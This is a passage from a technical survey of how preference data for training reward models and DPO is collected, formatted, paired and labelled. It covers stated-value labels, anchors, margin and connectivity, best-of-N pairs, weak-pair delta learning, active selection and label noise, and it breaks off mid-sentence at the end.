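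Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify each instance of backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's answers to ten problems, and found that the vast majority served no purpose. They infer that models cannot detect when backtracking is needed and so learn to do it by default. Another possible explanation is that R1's training did little to encourage brevity.

They also tested whether a judge would penalise backtracking. They paired correct answers to maths and logic problems, one that backtracked and one that did not, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them in place of a human annotator. To limit the effect of length, one version of the test used the shortest answer of each kind. Under standard labelling instructions, the judge preferred the direct answer in 72% of pairs from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 56% from LiveBench, a broader benchmark. When they asked only which answer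 was better, the figures rose to 78% and 70%. However, every answer in the test was correct, so the judge could not prefer a backtracking answer for avoiding a mistake. In an ordinary dataset, backtracking would win some comparisons for that reason, which might or might not outweigh the penalty.

Verifiable rewards avoid this problem when a program can check the final answer. For work such as research reports or trip planning, Zhao and colleagues suggest telling judges to call a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the tenants' example, the deposit question and the letter would become ties, leaving B as the only winner. This helps only if the task doesn't need finer distinctions. Developers could also tell judges to reward backtracking, but they would have to know in advance that it was useful.

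A more general remedy is to add a small number of cardinal judgements. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that the ratio stays below a fixed constant if the number of these judgements grows in proportion to (log m)². Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 would require only four times as many judgements. The result assumes that the judgements are accurate, and people may find cardinal judgements much harder to give than comparisons.

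### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. On a five-point rating scale, a 5 need not be five times as good as a 1, but $5 is worth five times as much as $1. Training then fits the gap between two scores to the stated amount w by minimising the average of

( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )²

where y′ is the better response. Five labellers valued more than 25,000 pairs drawn from HH-RLHF and from LMArena, which was then called Chatbot Arena. One of them put 6.34 on replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper explanation of data structures, but only 0.13 on a more formal definition of "nuclear family". The labellers reported that naming an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time each pair took.

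The labellers stated amounts but didn't actually pay them, and for some pairs they measured value against a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. They agreed with one another about 67% of the time on a small set of shared pairs. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on the same scale, which works only if the labellers judged pairs of similar importance.

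The most direct test of these amounts used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for DPO on ordinary comparisons. The two methods disagreed in only 48 of 401 cases, so preference strength seldom changed the choice of model. In those 48 cases, training on the amounts selected the preferred model 92% of the time, against 33% for DPO.

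The benefit was less clear when Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset. Both methods ranked the preferred response higher in only about half of held-out pairs. Accuracy weighted by the stated amounts was 56.7% for training on amounts and 52.8% for DPO. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, with 66.7% against 55.6%. The results also depended on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, unweighted accuracy was 65% for training on amounts and 50% for DPO. With a stronger penalty, both scored 34%.

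A simulation on a different dataset produced a much larger gain, with an average reward 50% higher than DPO's. But its labels were exact margins from a reward model, and people's estimates of such margins are far noisier.

### Inferring strength without asking

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate at which judges disagree about a pair of responses indicates the size of the gap in reward between them, but most datasets have only one label per pair, which is too few to measure that rate directly. Even exact rates might not show how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare a pair in which one response has an obvious spelling mistake with a pair in which one response gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the model would give both pairs a similarly large gap.

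Zhao and colleagues show that the problem can remain even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their values. Two responses worth 1 and 0.5 on one prompt then produce the same 2-to-1 odds as two worth 0.01 and 0.005 on another, so the labels contain no information about which prompt matters more. The fitted scores are the logarithms of the values, and the policy with the highest total score may not be the one with the highest total value. For judges who choose this way, Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows in proportion to m instead of √m. The bound is higher partly because this theorem allows some prompts to matter more than others.

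The Bradley–Terry formula describes how often judges choose each response within a given pair. It does not restrict how gaps vary from one pair to the next, which depends on the pairs the developer selected. Whitfill and Slocum's further argument against the model is therefore less convincing. They point out that the amounts in their dataset cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution would.

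Other records of the labelling process, such as response times, may help show how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the finding that people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. Because some people are quicker than others, the method compares response times only within a group, such as one labeller's choices. It ranks the comparisons in each group by apparent strength, then trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to those ranked higher. In simulations where response times did reflect strength, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of Bradley–Terry training.

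Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Response time did not help, perhaps because labellers were also filling in reasons and other details. Using labellers' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Using agreement among the four labellers raised it by 3.0 points, and matched the accuracy of Bradley–Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs. This helps a developer who already has several labels per pair, but collecting four labels for every pair costs much more than using 30% fewer pairs would save.

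### Absolute anchors and three-way choices

An even split between two responses can mean that everyone finds them equally good or that opinions differ sharply. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, separate these cases by giving each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. If rewards follow normal distributions, the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 is

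Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ here is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s leaves this probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to every r, so comparisons cannot fix the scale or the overall level.

Two questions about each response can fix both. Suppose judges say whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is good, and these thresholds lie at rewards τ₁ and τ₂. If shares q₁ and q₂ of the judges say yes, let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

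s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁

With the thresholds at 1 and 2, if 84% of judges call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and r = 2. If 69% call a second response acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and r is again 2. Judges comparing the two would split evenly, but opinions of the second vary twice as much. A developer who wants to avoid answers that some users will hate should choose the first.

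Fang and colleagues used an existing reward model or an AI judge to supply the anchor labels. On RewardBench, a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref scored 78–82% with anchors and 72–76% without them. Some of this gain may have come from knowledge the labelling models already had, rather than from the anchor format. On another benchmark, PPE-P, two of the anchored versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data scored 59.3%.

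Anchors do not resolve every trade-off between prompts, either. A weak joke and a recommendation to take a dangerous dose of medicine may both fall below "acceptable", though the dangerous recommendation matters far more. To capture that difference, the developer would have to define the thresholds by consequences as well as quality.

Asking judges to pick the best of three responses, rather than the better of two, gives more information about which responses appeal to the same people. Suppose A and A′ give the same advice in different words, B gives different advice, and judges split 50–50 on every pair. If people's tastes for the three responses are independent and equally variable, each response wins a third of three-way choices. If each person likes A and A′ equally, B wins half and the others win a quarter each. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues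 (2025) prove that when utilities are normally distributed, best-of-three choices can determine such correlations but pairwise comparisons cannot. Judges need not rank all three responses, because the share who would rank A above B above C equals the share who prefer B to C minus the share who pick B as the best of the three.

The number of choices needed grows roughly with the square of the number of items, because every pair has to appear together often enough. That is easier to achieve with a fixed menu than with free text, where responses rarely recur. In data on films, jokes and sushi, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues predicted people's choices 1 to 5 percentage points more accurately when they trained their model on three-way choices instead of pairs. But a simpler model that ignores correlations did about as well.

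The correlations were more useful for choosing a menu. For the best two kinds of sushi, the simpler model picked two kinds of tuna. The three-way model replaced one of them with sea urchin, and more people then found a favourite among the two. A developer who shows users several responses at once has a similar problem, and so has more to gain from modelling correlations than one whose policy writes a single answer.

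### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Ratings can show that two answers are both terrible, while a comparison only records which is better. To find out which format trains better reward models, researchers need both kinds of feedback on the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and were, to their knowledge, the first to compare the formats this way. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on five-point scales, then marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base model and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

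| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons weighted by stated strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons (direction only) | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7% |

The weighted versions multiply each record's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the stated strength of the preference. Ratings and weighted comparisons did almost equally well alone, and slightly better together. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than making full use of what the annotators recorded. But annotators rated the responses before comparing them, so their ratings may have influenced their choices. Comparisons still captured finer differences, since annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

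Later evidence gives less support to recording preference strength. On MultiPref, the gain from using stated strength was too small to distinguish from chance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* itself had found almost no benefit from weighting by strength when training a policy directly with DPO. The score on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, moved from 52.8 to 52.9. In *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model, annotators both rated responses and graded their preferences. Counting slight and clear wins separately did not change how the models ranked, but the extra options helped annotators feel confident in their choices.

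Annotators are more consistent with one another when they compare items than when they rate them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares the two formats for judgements of aesthetic quality. On a five-point scale, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. These habits largely cancel when the same person compares two items. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 when they made comparisons, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. Some differences in habit remain with comparisons, such as how often annotators called a tie, which ranged from never to about a quarter of pairs.

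High agreement can also reflect easy pairs. Annotators in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) compared how well captions fitted images. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but many of the comparisons were between items of very different quality. HelpSteer2's comparisons scored only 0.49 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, before Wang and colleagues removed outlying labels and contested pairs.

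*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that comparisons are often easier to make and more reliable than numerical judgements. Supporters of comparisons also have a good answer to the argument about trade-offs, which is that a developer who knows eviction questions matter more can collect more of them. With ten eviction questions for each deposit question and each letter, B would win ten comparisons and A only two. The developer then makes the cardinal judgement once, instead of asking for it thousands of times. A capable model will often learn to treat the three kinds of request differently anyway.

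This answer fails when important cases look like ordinary ones. If only one deposit question in fifty hides a serious legal problem, the developer may not know which questions to collect more of, and the policy may not detect which ones need extra care. A judge who reads both responses may notice what is at stake but can't record it in an ordinary comparison.

### Choosing a format

| Format | Best reason to use it | Main drawback |
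|---|---|---|
| Two-way comparison | Detects small differences and avoids most differences in how people use scales | Does not record how much a difference matters |
| Comparison with stated strength | Adds a rough measure of strength to the same task | Gains have been inconsistent |
| Rating of each response | Shows when both responses are bad | People use scales very differently |
| Two absolute anchors | Separates a mediocre response from a divisive one | Needs labels from several judges, or a model that can predict them |
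| Stated value of an improvement | Measures trade-offs between prompts | Amounts are hypothetical and noisy |
| Best of three | Shows which responses appeal to the same people | Needs many repeated choices |
| Response time or agreement | Requires no extra question | Time may not reflect strength, and agreement needs several labels per pair |

Comparisons that let judges mark both responses as unacceptable are a sensible default for a policy that writes one answer at a time. Stated values are most useful where some mistakes are much worse than others and are hard to anticipate from the prompt.

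A developer can run a small version of Whitfill and Slocum's test to check whether stated values are worth collecting. Labellers compare two models' answers to a handful of prompts, say how much each improvement is worth, and then choose which model they would rather have overall. If the comparisons predict that choice as well as the stated values do, the developer can spend the money on more comparisons instead.

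## Choosing prompts and response pairs

Two datasets of the same size, labelled by the same people in the same format, can produce reward models of quite different accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute much of the difference to two properties of the response pairs, margin and connectivity.

### Margin and connectivity

The margin is the difference in true score between two responses to the same prompt. When it is large, judges pick the better response more often, so fewer labels are needed to identify it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges pick the better response 75% of the time when the margin is 1.10, and it takes about 16 labels to distinguish that from an even split. When the margin is 0.1, they pick it 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 labels. A large margin also leaves the reward model more room for error. If the margin is 0.8, the model can misjudge it by anything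 less than 0.8 and still rank the responses correctly.

Some researchers use "margin" to mean a number that they subtract from the score gap in the training loss, so that the model has to score clear winners further above the losing responses. This changes the training but not the response pairs. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) took these numbers from GPT-4's grades and raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 60.8% to 61.7%.

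Connectivity describes how precisely the comparisons determine score differences among the responses on which the model will be tested. Suppose a prompt has six responses, split into two groups: A, B and C, and D, E and F. Judges compare each pair within a group 100 times. The only pair they compare across the groups is C and D, 16 times. If all six responses are about equally good, the standard error of the estimated gap between A and B is about 0.16. Between A and F it is 0.55, because that estimate depends on the 16 comparisons of C and D. Increasing the comparisons to 1,000 for every pair within the groups takes 5,400 more labels and reduces the A–F error only to 0.51. Adding 84 comparisons of C and D instead reduces it to 0.31.

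Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity as the lowest possible value of

E_data[ (Δf − Δg)² ] / Var_test( f − g )

where f and g are any two scoring functions that the model could represent, and Δf is the gap that f puts between the two responses in a record. Var_test is the variance of f − g across the test responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. In the example, let f and g agree except that f scores D, E and F one point higher. Their predictions differ on only 16 of the 616 records, so the numerator is 0.026. The denominator is 0.25, which makes the ratio 0.10, and connectivity cannot be higher than that. With the 84 extra labels, the same ratio is 0.57. If connectivity is zero, two scoring functions can agree on every pair in the dataset and still disagree on the test.

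Because long responses rarely appear in more than one pair, a text dataset's comparison graph consists of separate pairs, linked only by the features that the responses share. For a reward model that computes a weighted sum of features, connectivity depends on the combination of features on which the paired responses differ least. If the responses in every pair are equally warm but the test responses differ in warmth, connectivity is zero. Calculating connectivity doesn't require labels, so a developer can do it before paying for any.

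### How the two combine

A reward model can rank a test pair wrongly only if its error in the gap is at least as large as the margin. Pukdee and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on accuracy. For any threshold k above zero,

accuracy ≥ Pr( |margin| ≥ k ) − D · C / ( k² · λ )

Here λ is connectivity, D is a constant, and C is a term that shrinks as records accumulate and grows with the model's flexibility. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.8, and D · C / λ is 0.04. Accuracy is then at least 0.90 − 0.04/0.64, or about 84%. If connectivity halves, the guarantee falls to 77.5%. Since C shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records, restoring the original guarantee would take about four times as many records. The bound assumes that the model can represent the true scores, and it covers the worst case, so it is useful for comparing designs but not for predicting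 accuracy.

Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors in a simulation of 16 responses with known scores. They first spaced the scores evenly, which kept the responses in the same order but put the closest two 0.125 apart. With few records, this raised accuracy substantially, most of all on the pairs that had been closest. The gain shrank as the number of records grew.

They then varied how good the rejected responses were, from very poor ("easy") to very good ("hard"), while keeping the true scores fixed. At the hard extreme, a response scoring 1 was about nine million times as likely to enter the rejected pool as one scoring 0. Both extremes lowered connectivity and accuracy, because nearly all the comparisons involved the same few responses. However, choosing the rejected pool to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when margins were already large.

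One test on real data used a simple reward model, a single linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter language model, trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. The datasets included PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains responses annotated for harmlessness, and SHP, which comes from votes on Reddit. The test pairs all came from UltraFeedback, with new labels from a strong reward model.

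| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, and UltraFeedback beat SHP despite its lower connectivity. Both results fit the theory, but four datasets cannot confirm it, because they also differ in prompts, judges, response length and label noise. UltraFeedback had the further advantage of being tested on prompts like its own. The margins are estimates from fitted models, since the true margins are unknown. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and did no worse. A stronger test would vary connectivity by choosing different pairs from one dataset, with the same judge throughout.

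The results support first choosing prompts from the situations in which the developer will use the model, and then deciding how to pair the responses. HH-RLHF has plenty of pairs with a clear winner, but many of them concern safety and provide little information about which of two recipes or summaries is better. A developer with several candidate sets of prompts can generate a few thousand pairs from each and compare their connectivity to a sample of real requests.

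### What different pairs teach

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of pairing methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 open models from 12 families answer the UltraFeedback prompts, paired the answers in several ways, and had a language model judge them. They trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each resulting dataset, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The gains below are in percentage points over that model. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the reward-model column shows results on RewardBench 2.

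| Pairing method | Responses judged per prompt | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four against a random one of the rest | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best of 30 against worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Largest plausible gap (active selection) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Pairing responses from a strong model (Qwen3-32B) with responses from a weak one (Qwen3-0.6B) gave the best policy and by far the worst reward model. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to favour whatever the stronger model does more often than the weaker one, which is little help in ranking two answers when neither resembles the weaker model's. Performance also dropped sharply when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two similar algorithms, IPO and SimPO, and they blame the lack of variety in the pairs.

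Random pairs from many models, by contrast, cover a wide range of comparisons, which suits a reward model, but many of the pairs contain responses too similar in quality to help DPO much. They also mix differences in quality with differences in the models' styles.

A developer can instead sample one model twice on the same prompt. The responses then resemble what that model will write later, but they differ only in the ways its outputs normally vary. The developer can widen this variation by making sampling more random or by asking the model for deliberately different answers.

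Edited pairs, in which one response is a revision of the other, give the most control over what differs. If an editor adds one sentence of sympathy to an answer and changes nothing else, the label reflects only the judge's view of that addition. But a judge who compares each draft only with its own revision never weighs sympathy against, say, legal detail. To capture such trade-offs, the dataset also needs some ordinary pairs, in which several features differ at once.

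The DPO column also needs some caution because much of the gain from large gaps came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by a language model. Best-against-worst pairs raised that score by 28.9 points but lowered the score for following precise instructions by 1.6.

### Best-of-N pairs

Developers often sample N responses to a prompt, mark the best as chosen, and reject either the worst or a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive the scores that such pairs teach. The derivation is simplest if the rejected response is a separate draw from the same model. Let F(x, y) be the share of the model's responses to prompt x that are no better than y. When no single response is common, the chance that the best of N is y is about N · F^(N−1) times y's ordinary probability. The log ratio of the two pools is then

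r(x, y) ≈ (N − 1) · ln F(x, y) + constant

The gap in score between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is (N − 1) · ln(0.9/0.5), which is 0.59 for N = 2, 1.76 for N = 4 and 8.8 for N = 16. Rejecting the worst of a separate batch widens the gap to 6.6 for N = 4. The ranking is correct for every N, but the size of a gap reflects how many of the model's responses fall between the two, not how much better one is. If the model rarely writes anything that ranks between a harmless answer and a dangerous one, their scores are close.

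In practice, both responses usually come from the same batch, so the better of any two compared responses is always preferred, and no finite scores fit these preferences exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a model with bounded scores still approaches the separate-batch targets as N grows.

A larger N therefore widens every margin, but it also reduces connectivity. With N = 2, a quarter of pairs compare two responses from the model's worse half. With N = 16, that happens only when all 16 candidates come from the worse half, which is on average one prompt in 65,536. As N grows, the comparisons increasingly link the model's top response to all the others if the rejected response is picked at random, or only to its worst response if the rejected response is the worst candidate.

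The best N should therefore fall as the dataset grows. In simulation, larger values of N did better when there were few records. With 8,192 records or more, N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 it did better than N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, larger values also helped most when there were few records, but N = 2 only matched them as the dataset grew.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large number of candidate responses (N) when labels are scarce and a small number when generation is the main expense. The advice for scarce labels depends on how easily a judge can find the best of N. A knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for 16 candidates, rather than the log₂ N they give, which is the number of rounds. On UltraFeedback, 2,048 records with N = 16 matched 8,192 records with N = 2, so the larger N saves effort only if picking the best of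 16 takes less work than four ordinary comparisons. That is plausible for images a judge can scan at a glance, but much less so for long answers. A developer who did run the tournament could also train on all 15 results instead of one.

Developers can also change which responses are compared. The gap between two responses grows with the number of responses that fall between them, so Pukdee and colleagues suggest adding responses of intermediate quality between those that are most important to tell apart. For PKU-SafeRLHF, including more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while including more high-scoring ones hurt it substantially. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model's answers already clustered near the top, and removing some from the middle of that cluster helped. The right adjustment depends on where the model's responses lie relative to the test pairs, which a developer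 would have to measure first.

### Learning from pairs of weak responses

If a model learns from the difference between two responses, the chosen one may not need to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that pairs of weak responses can improve a stronger model, even when training it to imitate the better response in each pair would make it worse. They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using UltraFeedback with every response from a similarly strong or stronger model removed. Training the model to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0. Using DPO on the same pairs instead raised it from 57.8 to 59.0.

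They then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe whose preference data relied on responses from large models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labels. Their version used no labels. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every chosen response, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote every rejected one. The starting model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with these pairs, compared with 63.0 with the original data. Ai2 later used the same approach for Olmo 3.

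Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for logistic regression, in which a student model learns to prefer a better teacher's answers to a worse teacher's. Each teacher's parameters point partly in the right direction and partly in wrong ones. Subtracting the worse teacher's parameters from the better teacher's leaves a direction that is right on balance, however weak both teachers are. With many parameters, the remaining errors rarely overlap with the student's own, so the student improves at first. If training goes on too long, it picks up the teachers' errors.

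A smaller experiment shows how far a model can overshoot. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally put about 6 bold section headings in an answer. Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, and it then wrote 81, making nearly every word a heading. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that helps explain this. If the chosen and rejected pools are independent, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

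π₀(y | x) · ( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) )^(1/τ)

With τ at 0.1, a common setting, a response that is twice as frequent in the chosen pool as in the rejected one has its weight multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives the ideal rejected pool from the desired policy when the chosen responses come from the starting model. By that formula, a response needs to be only about 1.26 times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones to become ten times as likely. Real training stops well short of these limits, but a small, consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses can still change a model a great deal, whether or not the developer wanted that difference.

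### Quality of the chosen response or size of the gap

Geng and colleagues also built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until it matched that of the model being trained, and added little after that. The trained model got worse when the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, perhaps because DPO was teaching it to avoid rejected responses that were much better than its own.

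Pan and colleagues reach a different conclusion with the same starting model. They used a reward model to grade responses and built datasets that separately varied the quality of the chosen response and the gap between it and the rejected one. Raising the chosen response's quality at a similar gap improved the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap with identical chosen responses improved it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. They also found that DPO with fixed, high-quality chosen responses and fresh rejected ones from the policy did little better than imitating the chosen responses, with win rates of 37.6% and 35.8% on UltraFeedback.

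The two studies agree that widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stops helping once the gap is clear. They disagree about how good the chosen response must be, even on the same benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where training on Geng and colleagues' weak pairs scored 36.1, against 32.8 for the original Tülu 3 data. This may be because Pan and colleagues' low-quality responses were worse than the starting model's own, a range in which Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains. Until somebody tests this directly, it seems sensible to spend first on getting chosen responses at least as good as the model's own, then on making sure the rejected ones are visibly worse. Paying to widen the gap further probably won't help.

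### Whether difficult pairs help

Several studies find that DPO does better without the hardest pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured difficulty by training models on half of a dataset and calculating their loss on the other half. Training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9–16% over standard DPO. Mislabelling did not seem to be the main reason hard pairs did harm, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% in a second dataset did not prevent it. The best share of the data to keep rose with model size, from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

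A high loss on this measure means that the pair goes against the pattern in the rest of the dataset. Some of these pairs are noise, but others are real exceptions. If most labels favour the shorter answer, the filter will tend to remove the eviction question for which the longer answer was right. Removing it would hardly change a win rate over general prompts.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure, the gap between the two responses' ratings, which is below one point for about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback. DPO on 5,000 small-gap pairs gave worse results than DPO on 5,000 large-gap pairs. But the small-gap pairs became useful when the model was trained to imitate only the chosen responses. Two responses with similar ratings are often both good, so the chosen one can still be a fine example even if the model learns little from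 the comparison.

Part of the trouble comes from DPO's loss, which depends on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. The loss can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response tends to dominate because of the logarithm in the loss. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 changes the loss as much as raising the chosen response's from 0.02 to 0.04, although it moves half as much probability.

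A reward model doesn't generate text, so it doesn't have this problem, and it may have to rank responses of similar quality when it scores a policy's best attempts. A developer who wants to use one dataset for both reward modelling and DPO should therefore keep the difficult pairs, mark them, and leave them out of the DPO run only.

### Selecting pairs actively

Active selection uses what a model has learned so far to decide which pairs to label next. Melikidze and colleagues train a group of small networks that each predict a response's score, and treat their average as the estimate and their spread as the uncertainty. One of their two methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in score. Suppose response A scores 2.0 ± 0.5, B scores 1.0 ± 0.2 and C scores 1.2 ± 1.0. A could outscore B by up to 1.7 and C by up to 2.3, so the judge compares A with C. The networks then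 train on the new label, and the process repeats.

With their methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better DPO policies than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models gained less, and needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full original dataset. The methods reduce only the labelling, because 30 models still had to answer every prompt. Most of the benefit for DPO seems to come from large gaps between responses rather than from resolving uncertainty. For DPO, a method that picked the most uncertain pair did worse than random choice, and the unlabelled strong-over-weak pairs did slightly better than either active method.

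Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a larger saving at Google DeepMind. Their system updates a reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 labels, and uses uncertainty about rewards to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a policy trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. They extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million labels. The tenfold saving can't all be credited to pair selection, because it came partly from the continual updates and from a change to the learning rule that stopped performance from collapsing. The labels also came from a simulated judge, a larger reward model whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Human judges who disagree with one another would give the system a less consistent target.

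*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from actively selecting prompts and response pairs. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with a version of DPO that collects labels during training. Their selector took the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the response pairs with the largest differences in the policy's implied scores. Win rates were about the same as with random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Selection prevented some collapses in general ability in the weakest model, Gemma-2B, but helped much less in stronger ones.

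The choice of candidates may explain the conflict with Melikidze and colleagues' results. Oh and colleagues selected among samples from a single policy, which tend to be alike, whereas a pool from 30 models contains many poor pairs for a selector to avoid. Theory also suggests that the number of labels saved should vary between problems: *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee in which the number of labels needed depends on the particular problem instead of the worst case. For a developer whose candidates all come from one model, adding a second source of responses is probably a better first step than adding a selector.

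## Getting labels that reflect the judgement wanted

A well-chosen pair is useful only if its label records the judgement the developer wanted. Suppose one of two answers to a tenant gives the wrong deadline for disputing a deduction. A judge might choose that answer by clicking the wrong button, or because it sounds more confident and the judge never checks the deadline. Both mistakes produce the same label, but collecting more labels corrects only the misclick.

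### Random and systematic error

Random errors fall on either response regardless of its content, so they tend to cancel when votes are combined. If each judge picks the better response 70% of the time, a majority of five judges picks it 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 picks it 98% of the time. Systematic errors push judges in the same direction, so adding judges doesn't remove them. If a confident tone leads 60% of judges to choose the answer with the wrong deadline, a majority of 25 will choose it 85% of the time, and a larger panel will choose it even more often.

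Random errors also cancel across a dataset with one label per pair, because a reward model pools evidence from similar pairs, but they shrink the fitted reward gaps. If 90% of judges prefer A to B, swapping a random 20% of the labels lowers the share favouring A to 74% and the log-odds from 2.20 to 1.05, though A still ranks first.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved at 16% wrong labels for one model and at 33% for a larger one. A developer who watches only accuracy could easily miss this shrinkage. In RLHF, halving every gap has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

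In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 80.4% when a quarter of them were replaced with random labels, and to 75.7% when half were, though some of the random labels would have been right by chance. Shifting the graded labels systematically did less harm, with accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%, presumably because most shifts didn't change the order of the responses.

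Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that judges disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. It estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy, though the estimate may count sincere differences in values as noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested methods with label errors that were more likely on some examples than others. Accuracy dropped sharply as errors increased, and DPO was among the most sensitive methods.

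### Close differences and hidden ones

Judges who have limited time will miss some differences more often than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes this with a small change to the Bradley–Terry model:

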